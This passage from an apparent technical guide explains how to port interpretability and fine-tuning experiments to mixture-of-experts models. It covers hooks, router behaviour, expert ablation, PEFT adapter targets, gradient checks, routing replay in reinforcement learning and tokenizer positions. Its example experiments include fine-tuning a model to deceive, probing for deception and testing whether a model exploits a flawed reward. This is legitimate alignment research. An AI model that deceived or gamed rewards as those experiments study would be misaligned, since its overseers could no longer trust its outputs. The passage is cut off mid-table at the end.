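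The difference between 13.6 and 0.005 may be due more to the checkpoints than to the bugs. One number measures logits and the other a single component's output, and only the ERNIE checkpoint had trained weights. Attention in a small random model is often close to uniform, so a wrong rotation changes it little. A tiny checkpoint can help find such an error, but it can't show how much harm the error does in the full model.

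The order of operations can also cause errors. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat normalizes queries and keys after the rotation, but the bridge's own code normalizes them before it, so the adapter uses Hugging Face's attention code instead. Microsoft's BitNet has an extra normalization step before the attention output matrix, and omitting it changed the logits by hundreds.

### Overwritten activations and leftover hooks

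Some modules save memory by writing their output over their input. If an activation cache stores a reference to a tensor instead of a copy, the cached values can change after the hook has run. For example, if a hook saves a reference to a tensor containing (−1, 2) and the next module sets negative numbers to zero in place, the cache will then contain (0, 2). Copying the tensor with `clone()` before the in-place operation prevents this, as a post in the PyTorch forum thread *Confusion about using .clone* shows with a similar example.

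The sweep found this pattern in two models. Longformer's attention, which LED uses, divides its queries in place. Llama 4 adds the output of its routed experts to the shared expert's output in place. When PyTorch is tracking gradients for a hooked module, these operations can raise an error, so the adapters copy the tensor. They don't copy it when gradients are off, so the cache could then hold the combined output of the shared and routed experts under the shared expert's name. A quick check is to save both the tensor and a copy of it in the hook, then compare them after the forward pass.

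In-place operations can also corrupt activation patching. In the usual recipe, which appears in TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook returns an activation saved from another prompt. If a later module changes that tensor in place, the second run will patch in a different value from the first. Returning a copy prevents this.

Hooks left attached to a model can spoil a comparison. TransformerLens automatically removes temporary hooks after a `run_with_hooks` call or at the end of a `with model.hooks(...)` block, but a hook added with `add_hook` stays until the code removes it. If a steering hook is still attached during the baseline run, the baseline is steered as well, and the measured effect of steering is close to zero.

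### Activations on a different scale

An embedding hook may read the values before or after the model multiplies them by the square root of the residual stream's width, as the Marian and M2M100 adapters showed. Gemma also scales its embeddings, and at Gemma-2-9B's width of 3,584 the factor is about 60. A perturbation chosen for unscaled embeddings would therefore be far too weak on scaled ones.

For models that only add to the residual stream, a simple check is to sum the embedding and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks. The result should equal the final stream. If the hook reads unscaled embeddings, the sum will be off by a multiple of the embedding.

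During inference, Hugging Face's code for RWKV-4, a recurrent model, halves the hidden states at regular intervals between layers and adjusts the weights to keep the output the same. When the agent turned this rescaling off on one side of a comparison, the values from layer 6 onwards differed by a factor of exactly two. A steering vector of fixed size would have twice the relative strength on the side with rescaling. Setting α as a fraction of the stream's typical length at the chosen layer avoids most of these problems.

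### Choosing a layer in a model of different depth

A common starting point is to keep the same relative depth. Layer l of a model with L layers maps to about layer l × L′ / L of a model with L′ layers, so the sixteenth of Llama's 32 layers maps to the twentieth of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's 40. The layer type also matches here, because every fourth Qwen layer has full attention. The seventeenth Llama layer maps to the twenty-first Qwen layer, which is a Gated DeltaNet layer. A residual-stream probe can still use that layer, but a head-level experiment would have to move to the nearest full-attention layer.

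For encoder-decoder models, the agent also has to use the right layer count. One Blenderbot model has 2 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, and TransformerLens reports the decoder's count as the depth of the whole model.

Relative depth is only a guess about where the new model represents the same thing. It is safer to train a probe at every layer, choose the best layer on validation data, and report its accuracy on separate test data. Choosing and reporting on the same data inflates the reported accuracy. With 100 balanced test examples, a probe that has learned nothing scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 5 points. The best of 40 such probes would score about 61% if their errors were independent. The real inflation is smaller because probes at neighbouring layers make similar errors, but it grows with the number of layers, which favours the deeper model. If the original experiment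 used a fixed layer, rerunning it on the old model with the new selection procedure makes the comparison fairer.

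## Reading and changing activations in mixture-of-experts models

A probe on the residual stream works the same way whether a layer has one feed-forward block or 256 experts. Difficulties arise when an experiment reads values inside the mixture-of-experts block, or when it edits the residual stream, which can send tokens to different experts.

### The layer, step by step

For each token, the router takes the normalized residual stream vector x and computes one score per expert:

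r = W_r x

The layer keeps the set S of the k experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into gate weights:

g_e = exp(r_e) / Σ_{j∈S} exp(r_j)

Each chosen expert E_e also takes x as its input. The layer's output is the weighted sum

y = Σ_{e∈S} g_e E_e(x) + E_shared(x)

and the model adds y to the residual stream. The last term exists only in models with a shared expert, which processes every token. Some models multiply it by a weight of its own.

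Suppose a layer has three experts with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and k is 2. If the model chooses the top two experts and then applies the softmax to their scores, their gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) explains that the order of these steps differs between models. Some apply the softmax to all three scores first, which gives the top two experts weights of 0.67 and 0.24 unless the model rescales them to sum to one.

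DeepSeek-V3 instead applies a sigmoid to each score separately and uses a learned bias to balance the load between experts, according to Kempner Institute's *Routers*. The bias affects which experts the router chooses but not how much weight each chosen expert gets. A script that recomputes the choice without the bias will pick some wrong experts without raising an error. MiniMax-M2 has the same kind of router.

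An experiment may want to read any of these values:

| Quantity | Numbers per token and layer in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores | 256 | Seeing how close another expert came to selection |
| Chosen experts | 8 | Counting which experts process deceptive answers |
| Gate weights | 8 | Reproducing the same routing in another run |
| Outputs of the chosen experts | 8 × 2,048 | Measuring one expert's contribution |
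| Shared expert's output | 2,048 | Separating it from the routed experts |
| Combined output | 2,048 | Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders |

Storing each chosen expert's output separately takes about 13 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens across 40 layers at 16-bit precision, compared with 1.6 gigabytes for the combined outputs.

### Why hooks for dense models fail

PyTorch hooks attach to modules, and a single expert is often not a module. DeepSeek-V3's checkpoint has separate weights for experts 0 to 255. GPU code runs faster when it processes all experts in one operation, as the Hugging Face post *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* explains, so Transformers stacks the experts' weights into large tensors when it loads such a model. An agent that takes module names from the checkpoint may try to hook `experts.17` and get an error because the running model has no such module.

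The agent could instead patch the function that runs the experts, but Transformers has several versions of this function. Hugging Face's *Experts backends* describes them as different ways to execute the same computation, with `eager` as the reference. The `grouped_mm` version sorts tokens by expert, so its internal rows do not follow the order of the text. On a GPU, Transformers switches from `grouped_mm` to `batched_mm` after processing the prompt, so an edit patched into `grouped_mm` would stop working when generation begins. Calling `model.set_experts_implementation("eager")` avoids the switch but makes the model run somewhat slower.

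The shape of a block's output can also change. Llama 4's block flattens the batch, so four prompts of 100 tokens become 400 rows. In a dense model, `output[:, -1]` selects the last token of each prompt, but here it returns the last coordinate of each of the 400 vectors. Other blocks return a tuple containing both the output and the router scores.

Some layers have no experts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 uses ordinary feed-forward blocks in its first few layers, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*. An average over routers has to skip those layers.

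### What the TransformerLens adapters expose

TransformerLens wraps the whole block in a class called MoEBridge. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.moe module*, this class handles both tensors and tuples and has hooks for the block's input, its output and the router scores. The July 2026 sweep left much of the rest inside Hugging Face's code:

| Adapter | What it exposes | What stays inside the original code |
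|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Block input and output, router scores, shared expert | Router module and routed experts |
| MiniMax-M2 | Block input and output | The whole computation, including the sigmoid router |
| Qwen3.5-MoE | Block input and output, through code in the style of Qwen3-Next | Routed experts |
| ERNIE 4.5 MoE | Block input and output, shared expert where one exists | Router and routed experts |

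The log contains no mention of a hook on an individual routed expert for any of the four. For Llama 4, the adapter also restores the batch and position dimensions before the output hook fires, so the flattening problem affects only experiments that hook the raw module.

In a dense TransformerLens model, `hook_post` holds the activations of the neurons inside the feed-forward block, but MoEBridge uses the same name for the block's output. A script that ranks neurons by activation would therefore still run on an MoE model, but it would rank coordinates of the residual stream instead.

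The agent should also check the router hook, because it records nothing if the block returns only its output. To do this, the agent can compute W_r x from the block's input, apply the model's selection rule and compare the result with the experts the model used.

If an experiment needs individual experts' outputs, the agent can compute them from the same input. It slices each chosen expert's weights out of the stacked tensors, runs the expert on x and multiplies the result by the gate weight. The sum of these outputs, plus any shared expert's output, should match the block's recorded output. This test catches wrongly sliced weights, gate weights the script failed to rescale, and a forgotten shared expert.

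Rounding can complicate the comparison because if the eighth and ninth experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can swap them and change the output much more than the error itself would. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports this effect for Mixtral and recommends higher precision and unprocessed weights. Checking whether the chosen experts match before comparing outputs shows whether a mismatch comes from a swap.

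### How much data each expert gets

If a model routes each token to 8 of its 256 experts and uses the experts evenly, each expert receives 10,000 × 8 / 256, or about 312, of every 10,000 tokens. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) lists 8 of 128 experts active per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 4 of 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. With the same data and even routing, each expert would receive 625 tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 1,250 in GPT-OSS-20B.

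A probe on one expert's output in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 2,048 weights but only 312 examples, so it can usually fit the training labels perfectly even if they are random. Holding out a fifth of the tokens leaves about 62 for testing, which gives a probe at chance a standard error of roughly 6 points. Reporting only the best probe inflates the score, just as choosing the best layer does. With 256 probes at chance, the best would score about 68%.

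Many alignment experiments have even less data because they read only one token per answer. If routing were even, 500 answers would give each expert about 16 examples, and 10,000 examples per expert would require 320,000 tokens. Real routing is uneven, so rarely used experts would require more.

Routing also determines which tokens an expert receives. If deceptive answers in the dataset are more often about money, an expert that processes financial text will receive more of them, and its probe may learn the topic instead of deception. Filling in zeros for tokens that an expert did not process lets the probe detect the routing from the zeros. A probe on the combined output or the residual stream avoids these gaps because every token has a value there. It is the better default for a port unless the research question is about experts.

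### Separating an edit from the rerouting it causes

Adding a steering vector αv to the residual stream changes both what the experts compute and the router scores. Suppose the router picks the top eight experts, and the eighth leads the ninth by 0.2. If the edit lowers only the eighth's score by 0.3, the ninth replaces it. Later layers receive a changed stream, so their routing can change too. An ablation earlier in the model has the same side effect.

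*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang et al., 2026) measured how much changes in expert choice affect steering on Mixtral. Four steering methods succeeded only 9.5% of the time on average, but 51.8% of the time when the model kept the expert choices from its unsteered run. A researcher who ports a steering experiment without this comparison could wrongly conclude that the new model has no usable direction for the behaviour.

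To separate the two effects, the researcher records the chosen experts in a steered and an unsteered run, then forces each set of choices with and without the steering vector. Here is an invented example, with the share of honest answers in each condition:

| | Unsteered routing | Steered routing |
|---|---|---|
| No steering vector | 40% | 33% |
| Steering vector | 60% | 45% |

An ordinary steering experiment shows a gain of 5 points, from 40% to 45%. With routing fixed, the vector adds 20 points. The changed routing alone subtracts 7 points, and the interaction between the vector and the changed routing subtracts another 8.

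On a fixed text, this only requires replaying the recorded choices. During free generation, the steered model soon writes different words, so the recorded choices no longer match the text. The agent must then run the unsteered model on the text written so far and copy its choices for each new token, which roughly doubles the computation. The researcher must also decide whether to freeze the gate weights as well as the choice of experts. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), the model recomputes the weights for the assigned experts, and other layers route normally unless an experiment fixes them too.

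RARE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, removes the part of a steering vector u that affects the router:

u′ = u − QQᵀu

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the row space of W_r, so W_r u′ = 0 and the router's scores stay the same. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this projection removes at most 256 of 2,048 dimensions. The scores are guaranteed to stay the same only when u′ is added directly to the router's input. If a port adds u′ to the residual stream before normalization, the scores can change. RARE also corrects the inputs to selected later routers, using values from an unsteered run.

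Across six models, RARE raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of preference for truthful answers, from 41.0% to 58.6%. Much of this gain depends on how RARE estimates the steering direction, because estimating it with a simple difference of means reached only 46.5% with the same routing protection. In a fact-editing test, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%. But the share of neighbouring facts that stayed correct fell from 85.0% to 22.9%, so protecting the routing did not make the edits precise.

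### Forcing and removing experts

Some experiments change the routing on purpose. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) added a fixed bonus to one expert's router score in each of several layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They chose experts that the model normally uses for a particular kind of token. When they routed the colon in a Python type annotation to the experts normally used for colons in clock times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the output. When they used random experts instead, digits made up 2%.

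Topics were harder to control. Experts chosen using Chinese religious words raised the probability of English religious words to 7.1 times the level with random experts, but that probability was still below 1%, and the generated text hardly changed. Scoring only the generated text would have missed this effect, so a port should keep the original experiment's measure.

The bonus also raised the chosen expert's gate weight to about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for a typical top expert. The religion experts still raised the probability to 3.45 times the unsteered level at a weight of 0.42, but the effect disappeared at 0.125. Athmaram and colleagues say the method changes only which experts run, but this is strictly true only in the first steered layer, because that layer's output changes the input to the next.

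The same bonus can have a different effect on another model. Qwen3 rescales its gate weights to sum to one and OLMoE doesn't, so in OLMoE the bonus raised the total weight of the chosen experts from about 0.4 to 0.98. The digit experiment failed in OLMoE until Athmaram and colleagues restored the normal total. Digits then rose from 4% to 28% of the output.

"Removing an expert" can also mean several things. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, removing the top expert could leave any of these weights:

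| Method | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|
| Set the expert's output to zero | 0.27 | 0 |
| Also rescale the remaining weights | 1.00 | 0 |
| Lower its score so that another expert replaces it | 0.73 | 0.27 |

*Routes of Reasoning* (2026) uses the replacement method, following the 2025 method SteerMoE. It moves an expert's score below all the others to remove the expert, or above them to force it in, and the model then recomputes its choice of experts and their gate weights. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) zeroes the expert's weights instead. For one medical prompt, this reduced the probability of the word "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Athmaram and colleagues found no reliable drop when they removed single experts across 42 to 64 prompts per topic. The studies used different models, and a large effect on one prompt is weak evidence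 about an expert's general role. If an agent changes how experts are removed when it ports an ablation, the results will not be comparable.

### What studies have found inside the experts

Even when a block clearly matters, its effect may not come from a single expert. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restores parts of the computation from a clean run. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restoring one expert in layer 44 produced 51.4% of the recovery from restoring the whole block. In Mixtral, restoring the selected expert produced less recovery than restoring others active in the same layer, but the selected pair did better than other pairs. Both results assume fixed routing and concern only the last token of the prompt. Porting an experiment between these models would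 require testing sets of experts as well as single ones.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of three layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because that output is a weighted sum, they could split the activation of each active feature f exactly between the experts:

z_f = c_f + Σ_{e∈S} g_e (w_f · E_e(x))

Here w_f is the feature's encoder vector and c_f is a constant. In each layer, 57% to 62% of the features had exactly one expert that contributed at least a fifth of the activation on average. An even split among all 128 experts would give each less than 1%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also has a shared expert, so a port needs another term for its contribution, or the terms will not sum to the activation.

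Gate weights were a poor substitute for these contributions. In layer 30, the largest gate weight averaged 0.231, while the largest contribution to a feature averaged 0.512. Counting how often the router chooses an expert is cruder still, because it leaves out the gate weight.

In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) built the routing into the autoencoder by giving each expert its own small dictionary. On one block of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, this autoencoder explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs, compared with 38.7% when they randomized which dictionary belonged to which expert. They have not tested whether its features are interpretable or have the expected causal effects, so it is not yet a proven replacement for an ordinary autoencoder in a steering experiment.

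Researchers still disagree about what experts specialize in. Zhuo and colleagues found separate experts for Java and for front-end web code, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also describes experts as fine-grained task specialists. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing reflects the geometry of the model's internal vectors and not necessarily a subject area. Either way, an expert's number has no meaning outside that model. If the original experiment ablated expert 50 in layer 30, the coding agent has to search for experts with a similar effect in the new model, and it may find none.

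## Porting fine-tuning scripts, with mixture-of-experts models as the hard case

A LoRA script loads a model, specifies which weight matrices get adapters, computes a loss, takes optimizer steps, saves the adapter and often merges it into the model. An agent can usually port each step by changing a line or two. With a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, several of these lines can cause the script to train the wrong weights, or the right weights with wrong gradients, while the loss falls as expected.

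### Loading the model and choosing a number format

At 16-bit precision, Llama 3.1 8B takes about 16 GB of memory. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses only 3 billion parameters per token but takes about 70 GB, because any token may need any expert. In *FSDP Training on DGX Spark GB10 UMA*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user tried to split this model across three machines, but each machine first loaded all 69 GB, the kind of error that is at least easy to notice.

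Many large MoE checkpoints store their weights in 8-bit or 4-bit floating point (FP8 or FP4). Transformers added adapter training on FP8 weights in version 5.22.0, according to Releasebot. The same release cut the peak memory of the backward pass through an MoE layer from 28.9 to 2.8 GiB at 8,000 tokens. With an older version, the agent can convert the FP8 weights to 16 bits by loading the model with `FineGrainedFP8Config(dequantize=True)`, as Hugging Face documents. This doubles the memory for the weights. It also changes the activations slightly, because the FP8 code rounds activations as well as weights. An experiment should therefore use one format throughout.

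A quantization tool that converts only linear modules may leave the experts unquantized. This mistake is visible in memory use, because Qwen3.5's routed experts need about 64 GB at 16 bits and only 16 GB at 4 bits.

### Target modules that skip the experts

Most LoRA scripts use PEFT, Hugging Face's library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A script for Llama typically gives PEFT seven module names: `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` and `o_proj` for attention, and `gate_proj`, `up_proj` and `down_proj` for the feed-forward block. PEFT adds an adapter to every linear module with a matching name.

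The stacked tensors that hold a layer's routed experts in Transformers 5, `experts.gate_up_proj` and `experts.down_proj`, are bare parameters and not modules, so PEFT's `target_modules` setting cannot reach them, as VeOmni's *LoRA Fine-Tuning* explains. (VeOmni is a training library with its own version of LoRA.)

PEFT raises an error if none of the target module names match, but in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B some do. The shared expert is an ordinary feed-forward block with linear modules called `gate_proj`, `up_proj` and `down_proj`. An agent that looks for these names in the list of adapters will find them and may wrongly conclude that the routed experts have adapters too. The attention names match only 10 of the 40 layers, because the Gated DeltaNet layers use other names for their matrices.

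Upgrading a library can cause the same error even if the model stays the same. Older implementations stored the experts as a list of separate modules, and code from vLLM still handles both layouts. A script that trained the experts under the old layout can therefore skip them under the new one.

A PEFT script needs a second setting, `target_parameters`, to train stacked experts. PEFT 0.17.0 introduced it as an experimental feature, according to release notes on SourceForge, and Transformers 5 requires at least PEFT 0.18.0. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide for PEFT 0.20.0 gives `mlp.experts.gate_up_proj` and `mlp.experts.down_proj` as the names for Qwen3's MoE models. The Llama 4 names use `feed_forward` instead of `mlp`. VeOmni translates the seven dense names for the MoE models it supports, so the same list can train the experts in VeOmni but not in PEFT.

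Adding LoRA adapters to the experts can also force a change in dropout. According to FriendliAI's model card for *qwen3 30b a3b peft18 moe lora demo*, PEFT requires a LoRA dropout of zero for expert parameters. If the original script used a dropout of 0.05, the simplest port turns dropout off for the attention adapters too. The researcher should record this small difference from the original experiment.

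### Counting the trainable parameters

An adapter of rank r on a matrix with n inputs and m outputs has r(n + m) trainable numbers. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the residual stream has width 2,048 and each expert has width 512. At rank 16, one layer gives these counts:

| Part of the layer | Calculation | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 256 routed experts, separate gate and up adapters | 256 × 3 × 16 × (2,048 + 512) | 31,457,280 |
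| 256 routed experts, one adapter for gate and up together | 256 × 16 × (2,048 + 1,024 + 512 + 2,048) | 23,068,672 |
| Shared expert | 3 × 16 × (2,048 + 512) | 122,880 |
| Full attention | Query, key, value and output matrices | 344,064 |

The attention figure assumes that the query matrix also produces the attention gate. Without the gate, the figure would be 278,528. Either way, the routed experts have roughly a hundred times as many trainable parameters as attention.

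The first two rows differ because they use different libraries. VeOmni gives the gate and up halves of the stacked tensor separate adapters, so a layer has about 31.5 million expert parameters. PEFT treats the tensor as one matrix, so the two halves share an A matrix and the count is about 23.1 million. An agent that expects 31.5 million from a PEFT script would mistake the lower count for a bug.

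The totals for the whole model show the error clearly:

| Model and PEFT targets | Trainable parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, seven names | 42 million | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the same seven names | 8 million | 0.02% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, seven names plus routed experts at rank 16 | 931 million | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, seven names plus routed experts at rank 1 | 66 million | 0.2% |

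PEFT's `print_trainable_parameters()` prints the total, which is enough to raise suspicion but does not show where the parameters are. A short loop lists them:

```python
for name, p in model.named_parameters():
    if p.requires_grad:
        print(name, tuple(p.shape), p.numel())
```

Before running the loop, the agent should calculate the expected parameter count for each component from the configuration file, then compare it with the loop's count. It should also run the loop before splitting the model across machines. In the forum post about Qwen3.5, the user counted 11.55 billion parameters per machine for a 34.66-billion-parameter model, because each machine counted only its own third.

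### Comparing an attention-only fine-tune with a dense one

Training only the attention matrices saves a lot of memory. At 32-bit precision with the Adam optimizer, 931 million adapter parameters need about 15 GB for their weights, gradients and optimizer state. But leaving out the experts changes the experiment. In the Llama script, about two thirds of the trainable parameters are in the feed-forward blocks. If the Qwen port trains only attention and the model doesn't learn to deceive, the researcher can't tell whether the model resisted the training or the adapters were in the wrong place.

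One useful control is to retrain the old model, Llama, with attention adapters only. If it also fails to learn deception, the choice of adapter targets is the likely cause. If Llama succeeds and Qwen fails, the targets are a less likely cause but still a possible one, because only a quarter of Qwen's layers use full attention.

Adding adapters to every expert doesn't recreate the dense setup either. With even routing, each expert processes one token in 32, so its adapter learns from far less data than an adapter on a dense block. VeOmni can instead train a single set of adapters that all the experts in a layer share. Every token then trains the same adapters, as in a dense model, but the experts can't learn different updates. *Parameter-Efficient Routed Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods often fail to take advantage of an MoE model's routing, and studies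 adapters with their own routing. None of this establishes which setup is closest to a dense fine-tune, so a researcher whose main claim depends on the comparison should try at least two setups.

### The loss and the router

The loss should count only the tokens the model is meant to learn, usually those of the assistant's answer, and a new chat template can change which tokens are counted. The loss scaling also needs checking, because scripts often add up gradients over several small batches before each optimizer step. Transformers 5.19.0 added a setting, `loss_is_scaled_for_ga`, that specifies whether a custom loss already accounts for this. If it is set incorrectly, the gradients can be off by a factor equal to the number of batches. Adam's updates are mostly unaffected because it rescales gradients, but gradient clipping and the logged loss will be wrong.

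Scripts also save time by packing several short examples into one sequence. In a recurrent layer such as Gated DeltaNet, the running state can carry over from one example to the next if the code doesn't keep the boundaries between them. Since version 5.20.0, Transformers raises an error when one of its slower fallbacks would ignore those boundaries.

LoRA freezes the original weights, including the router's, unless the script targets them. A frozen router can still choose different experts after training, because the adapters change its input. Freezing the router is a sensible default for a port, since it leaves fewer differences between the model before and after training. PEFT's `all-linear` option targets the router if it is a linear module but not if it is a bare parameter, so whether the router is trained depends on an implementation detail.

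When developers pretrain an MoE model, they often add a load-balancing loss so that a few experts don't receive most of the tokens. A common form is

L_balance = E Σ_e f_e p_e

Here E is the number of experts, f_e is the share of routing choices that go to expert e, and p_e is the average probability the router gives that expert. The term is 1 when the model uses all experts equally and approaches E as routing concentrates on one expert. The training code multiplies the term by a small coefficient and adds it to the main loss.

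In several Transformers models, including Mixtral, the `output_router_logits` setting both returns the router's scores and adds the load-balancing loss. Turning it on to record routing during training therefore also changes the training. Freezing the router doesn't prevent this, because gradients still pass through it to the adapters before it, which then learn to spread tokens more evenly across experts. Since version 5.19.0, every MoE model whose router computes these scores returns them under this setting, so the agent should read the installed version's forward method to see what else the setting does. Uneven routing may be natural on a small dataset about one topic, so a fine-tune with a frozen router can usually leave out the load-balancing loss.

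Laguna balances its experts with a learned router bias rather than an extra loss, according to overctrl's *release notes* (2026). DeepSeek-V3's router also has such a bias. Agents should not assume that a training library can keep balancing experts this way during fine-tuning. DeepSpeed's *AutoEP (Automatic Expert Parallelism)* rejects the relevant setting for DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M3 with a visible error.

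### Wrong gradients behind a correct loss

Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs. The Transformers commit *Fix wrong gradients for all non-expert parameters in expert-parallel training* (SemanticDiff) corrected an error in how the library handled this. Each GPU computed the gradient of the routing weights only for its own experts, and the library did not sum these partial gradients across GPUs. As a result, the router and every parameter before the MoE block, including the attention matrices, received incomplete gradients. This would have affected even a LoRA applied only to attention.

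Releasebot lists two more gradient errors that Hugging Face fixed in October 2026. The experts' gradients were zero at 16-bit precision with some combinations of expert parallelism and sharding. A fast version of the rotary embedding gave incorrect gradients, so the library now uses it only for inference.

Comparing logits with the reference implementation cannot find errors that leave the forward pass correct, so the agent should also compare gradients. It can run one batch through a tiny random checkpoint on a single GPU, repeat this with the full parallel setup, and check that the gradients agree. LoRA's B matrices start at zero, so the gradients of the A matrices are zero at the first step even in a correct script. The first comparison should therefore use the gradients of B.

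Because B starts at zero, an expert whose part of B is still exactly zero after training never received a gradient. Either the router sent it no tokens or the training code has a bug, and a count of tokens per expert will show which.

### Learning rate and adapter scale

The old learning rate may not suit the new model, and the PEFT guide gives no rule for adjusting it when moving from a dense model to an MoE one. One reason for caution is that experts that process few tokens get much noisier gradients but can still take steps of nearly normal size, because Adam makes the size of an update largely independent of the size of the gradient.

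Changing the rank can also change the adapter's strength, because PEFT multiplies each update BA by `lora_alpha` / r. To keep the number of parameters close to that of a dense model, Hugging Face recommends dividing the rank by the number of experts, with a minimum of 1. For rank 16 and 256 experts, this gives each expert rank 1. If `lora_alpha` stays at 32, as in Hugging Face's example, the multiplier is 2 for attention, still at rank 16, and 32 for the experts. That may work well, but the researcher should know about the difference, which the `alpha_pattern` setting can remove.

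Trying three or four learning rates and scoring each on held-out examples is safer than copying the old model's learning rate. The old model should get the same search so that the comparison is fair. Training both models for the same number of steps can still leave one much more deceptive than the other. If the experiment tests how well a probe detects deception, the researcher could instead train each model until it reaches a set rate of lying on held-out prompts, using the same rate for both.

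### Saving, reloading and merging

During LoRA training, checkpoints from Transformers' `Trainer` contain only the adapter, so the program that loads one has to attach it to the right weights. An adapter saved by VeOmni will load in PEFT, but PEFT treats the expert adapter weights as unexpected keys and drops them unless VeOmni's own wrappers are in place. The evaluation would then test a model with only the other adapters, such as those on attention. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.conversion.peft bridge* lists functions that convert expert adapters to PEFT's file layout.

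To catch this error, the agent can save the trained model's logits for a few prompts, reload the adapter in a new process and compare the logits. The reloaded logits should match the trained model's and differ from the base model's. The comparison with the base model is necessary because an adapter that never trained would pass the first check.

Hugging Face recommends merging expert adapters before inference, because PEFT otherwise computes the update for every expert even when a token uses only a few. The script has to save and use the model that `merge_and_unload()` returns. Merging also rounds the weights, which can erase small updates. Near a weight of 1, neighbouring 16-bit (bfloat16) values are about 0.008 apart, so an update smaller than 0.004 disappears. In the common FP8 format the gap is 0.125, and an update of 0.06 disappears. Merging at higher precision and repeating the logit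 comparison shows whether the rounding matters. The researcher can also skip the merge and run the adapter in vLLM, which has supported adapters on stacked experts since version 0.11.2.

### Reinforcement learning with two engines

Some alignment experiments use reinforcement learning, for example to see whether a model learns to exploit a flawed reward. A serving engine samples the answers, and separate training code computes how probable each sampled token was. Many algorithms then use the ratio

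ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | c_t) / μ(y_t | c_t)

Here y_t is the sampled token, c_t is the text before it, μ is the token's probability in the serving engine, and π_θ is its probability in the training code. Before the first update, the serving engine and the training code have the same weights, so the ratio should be 1.

In an MoE model, small numerical differences between the serving engine and the training code can change which experts the router picks. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a reinforcement learning framework, explains that this can happen independently at every layer and for every token. Suppose the serving engine sends a token to experts 2 and 7, but the training code sends it to experts 2 and 5. If the sampled token has a probability of 0.5 under the first route and 0.4 under the second, the ratio is 0.8. The algorithm then treats a rounding difference as a change in the model's behaviour.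 Over thousands of steps, such errors can make training unstable or cause it to collapse.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a fix called Rollout Routing Replay (R3). The serving engine records the experts it chose for each token, and the training code uses the same experts but computes their gate weights from its own current router scores. Gradients therefore still reach the router and it can keep learning, as *T1* (2026) points out. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the record holds 320 expert IDs per token (8 in each of 40 layers), which is only about 3 megabytes for 10,000 tokens at one byte per ID. The record must line up exactly with the sampled tokens, so the training code has to reuse those tokens instead of tokenizing the text again.

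Reports differ on how much R3 helps. In *Relax* (2026), R3 reduced the mismatch in log probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, both in the Relax framework and in verl, but the reward followed the same course with and without it. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, calls replay the single most important MoE-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. It discusses routing to one expert per token, where a changed choice replaces the whole routed output. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight experts per token, and a rounding difference usually swaps only the lowest-ranked one. This might explain part of the disagreement, although the ZAYA1 assessment comes from the developers' own training run and not a controlled comparison.

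R3 does nothing for dense models, and Miles' developers expect it to have a limited effect in asynchronous training, which has many other sources of mismatch. It matters more when the sampler deliberately chooses experts in an unusual way. In *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the sampler explores different sets of experts, which the training code would not select again without a record of the sampler's choices.

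An agent porting such an experiment from a dense model may have no reason to look for this problem, because the old code never had it. In Miles, the option `--use-rollout-routing-replay` turns on R3. Before the first update, the agent should run both engines on the same tokens, with replay off and then on, and report the average difference in log probability. It should also compare the sets of experts that the two engines choose for each token and layer. *Router Drift Control* (2026) distinguishes these sets in its notation. With replay on, they should be identical. If they aren't, the routing record is misaligned, and a subsequent failure to learn isn't evidence about whether the model would exploit the reward.

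## Tokenizers, chat templates and token positions

Experiment code depends on exact tokens and their positions. A probe reads the residual stream at one position, often the last token of the prompt. Activation patching copies values from one prompt to another position by position, so the two prompts' tokens have to line up. An evaluation may score an answer by the logit of a single token, and a fine-tuning script has to exclude everything before the reply from the loss. A new tokenizer or chat template can break any of these even when every hook works.

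### One conversation under two tokenizers

*Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* (2025) prints the token IDs of a short conversation for small relatives of the two models in the porting illustration. The user asks "What is better than ugly?" and the assistant replies "Beautiful." The input has no system message, but both templates add one. Counting from zero, the tokens are in these positions:

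| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Start token (128000) | Marker that opens a message (151644) |
| Added system message, with its markers | 1–25 | 0–20 |
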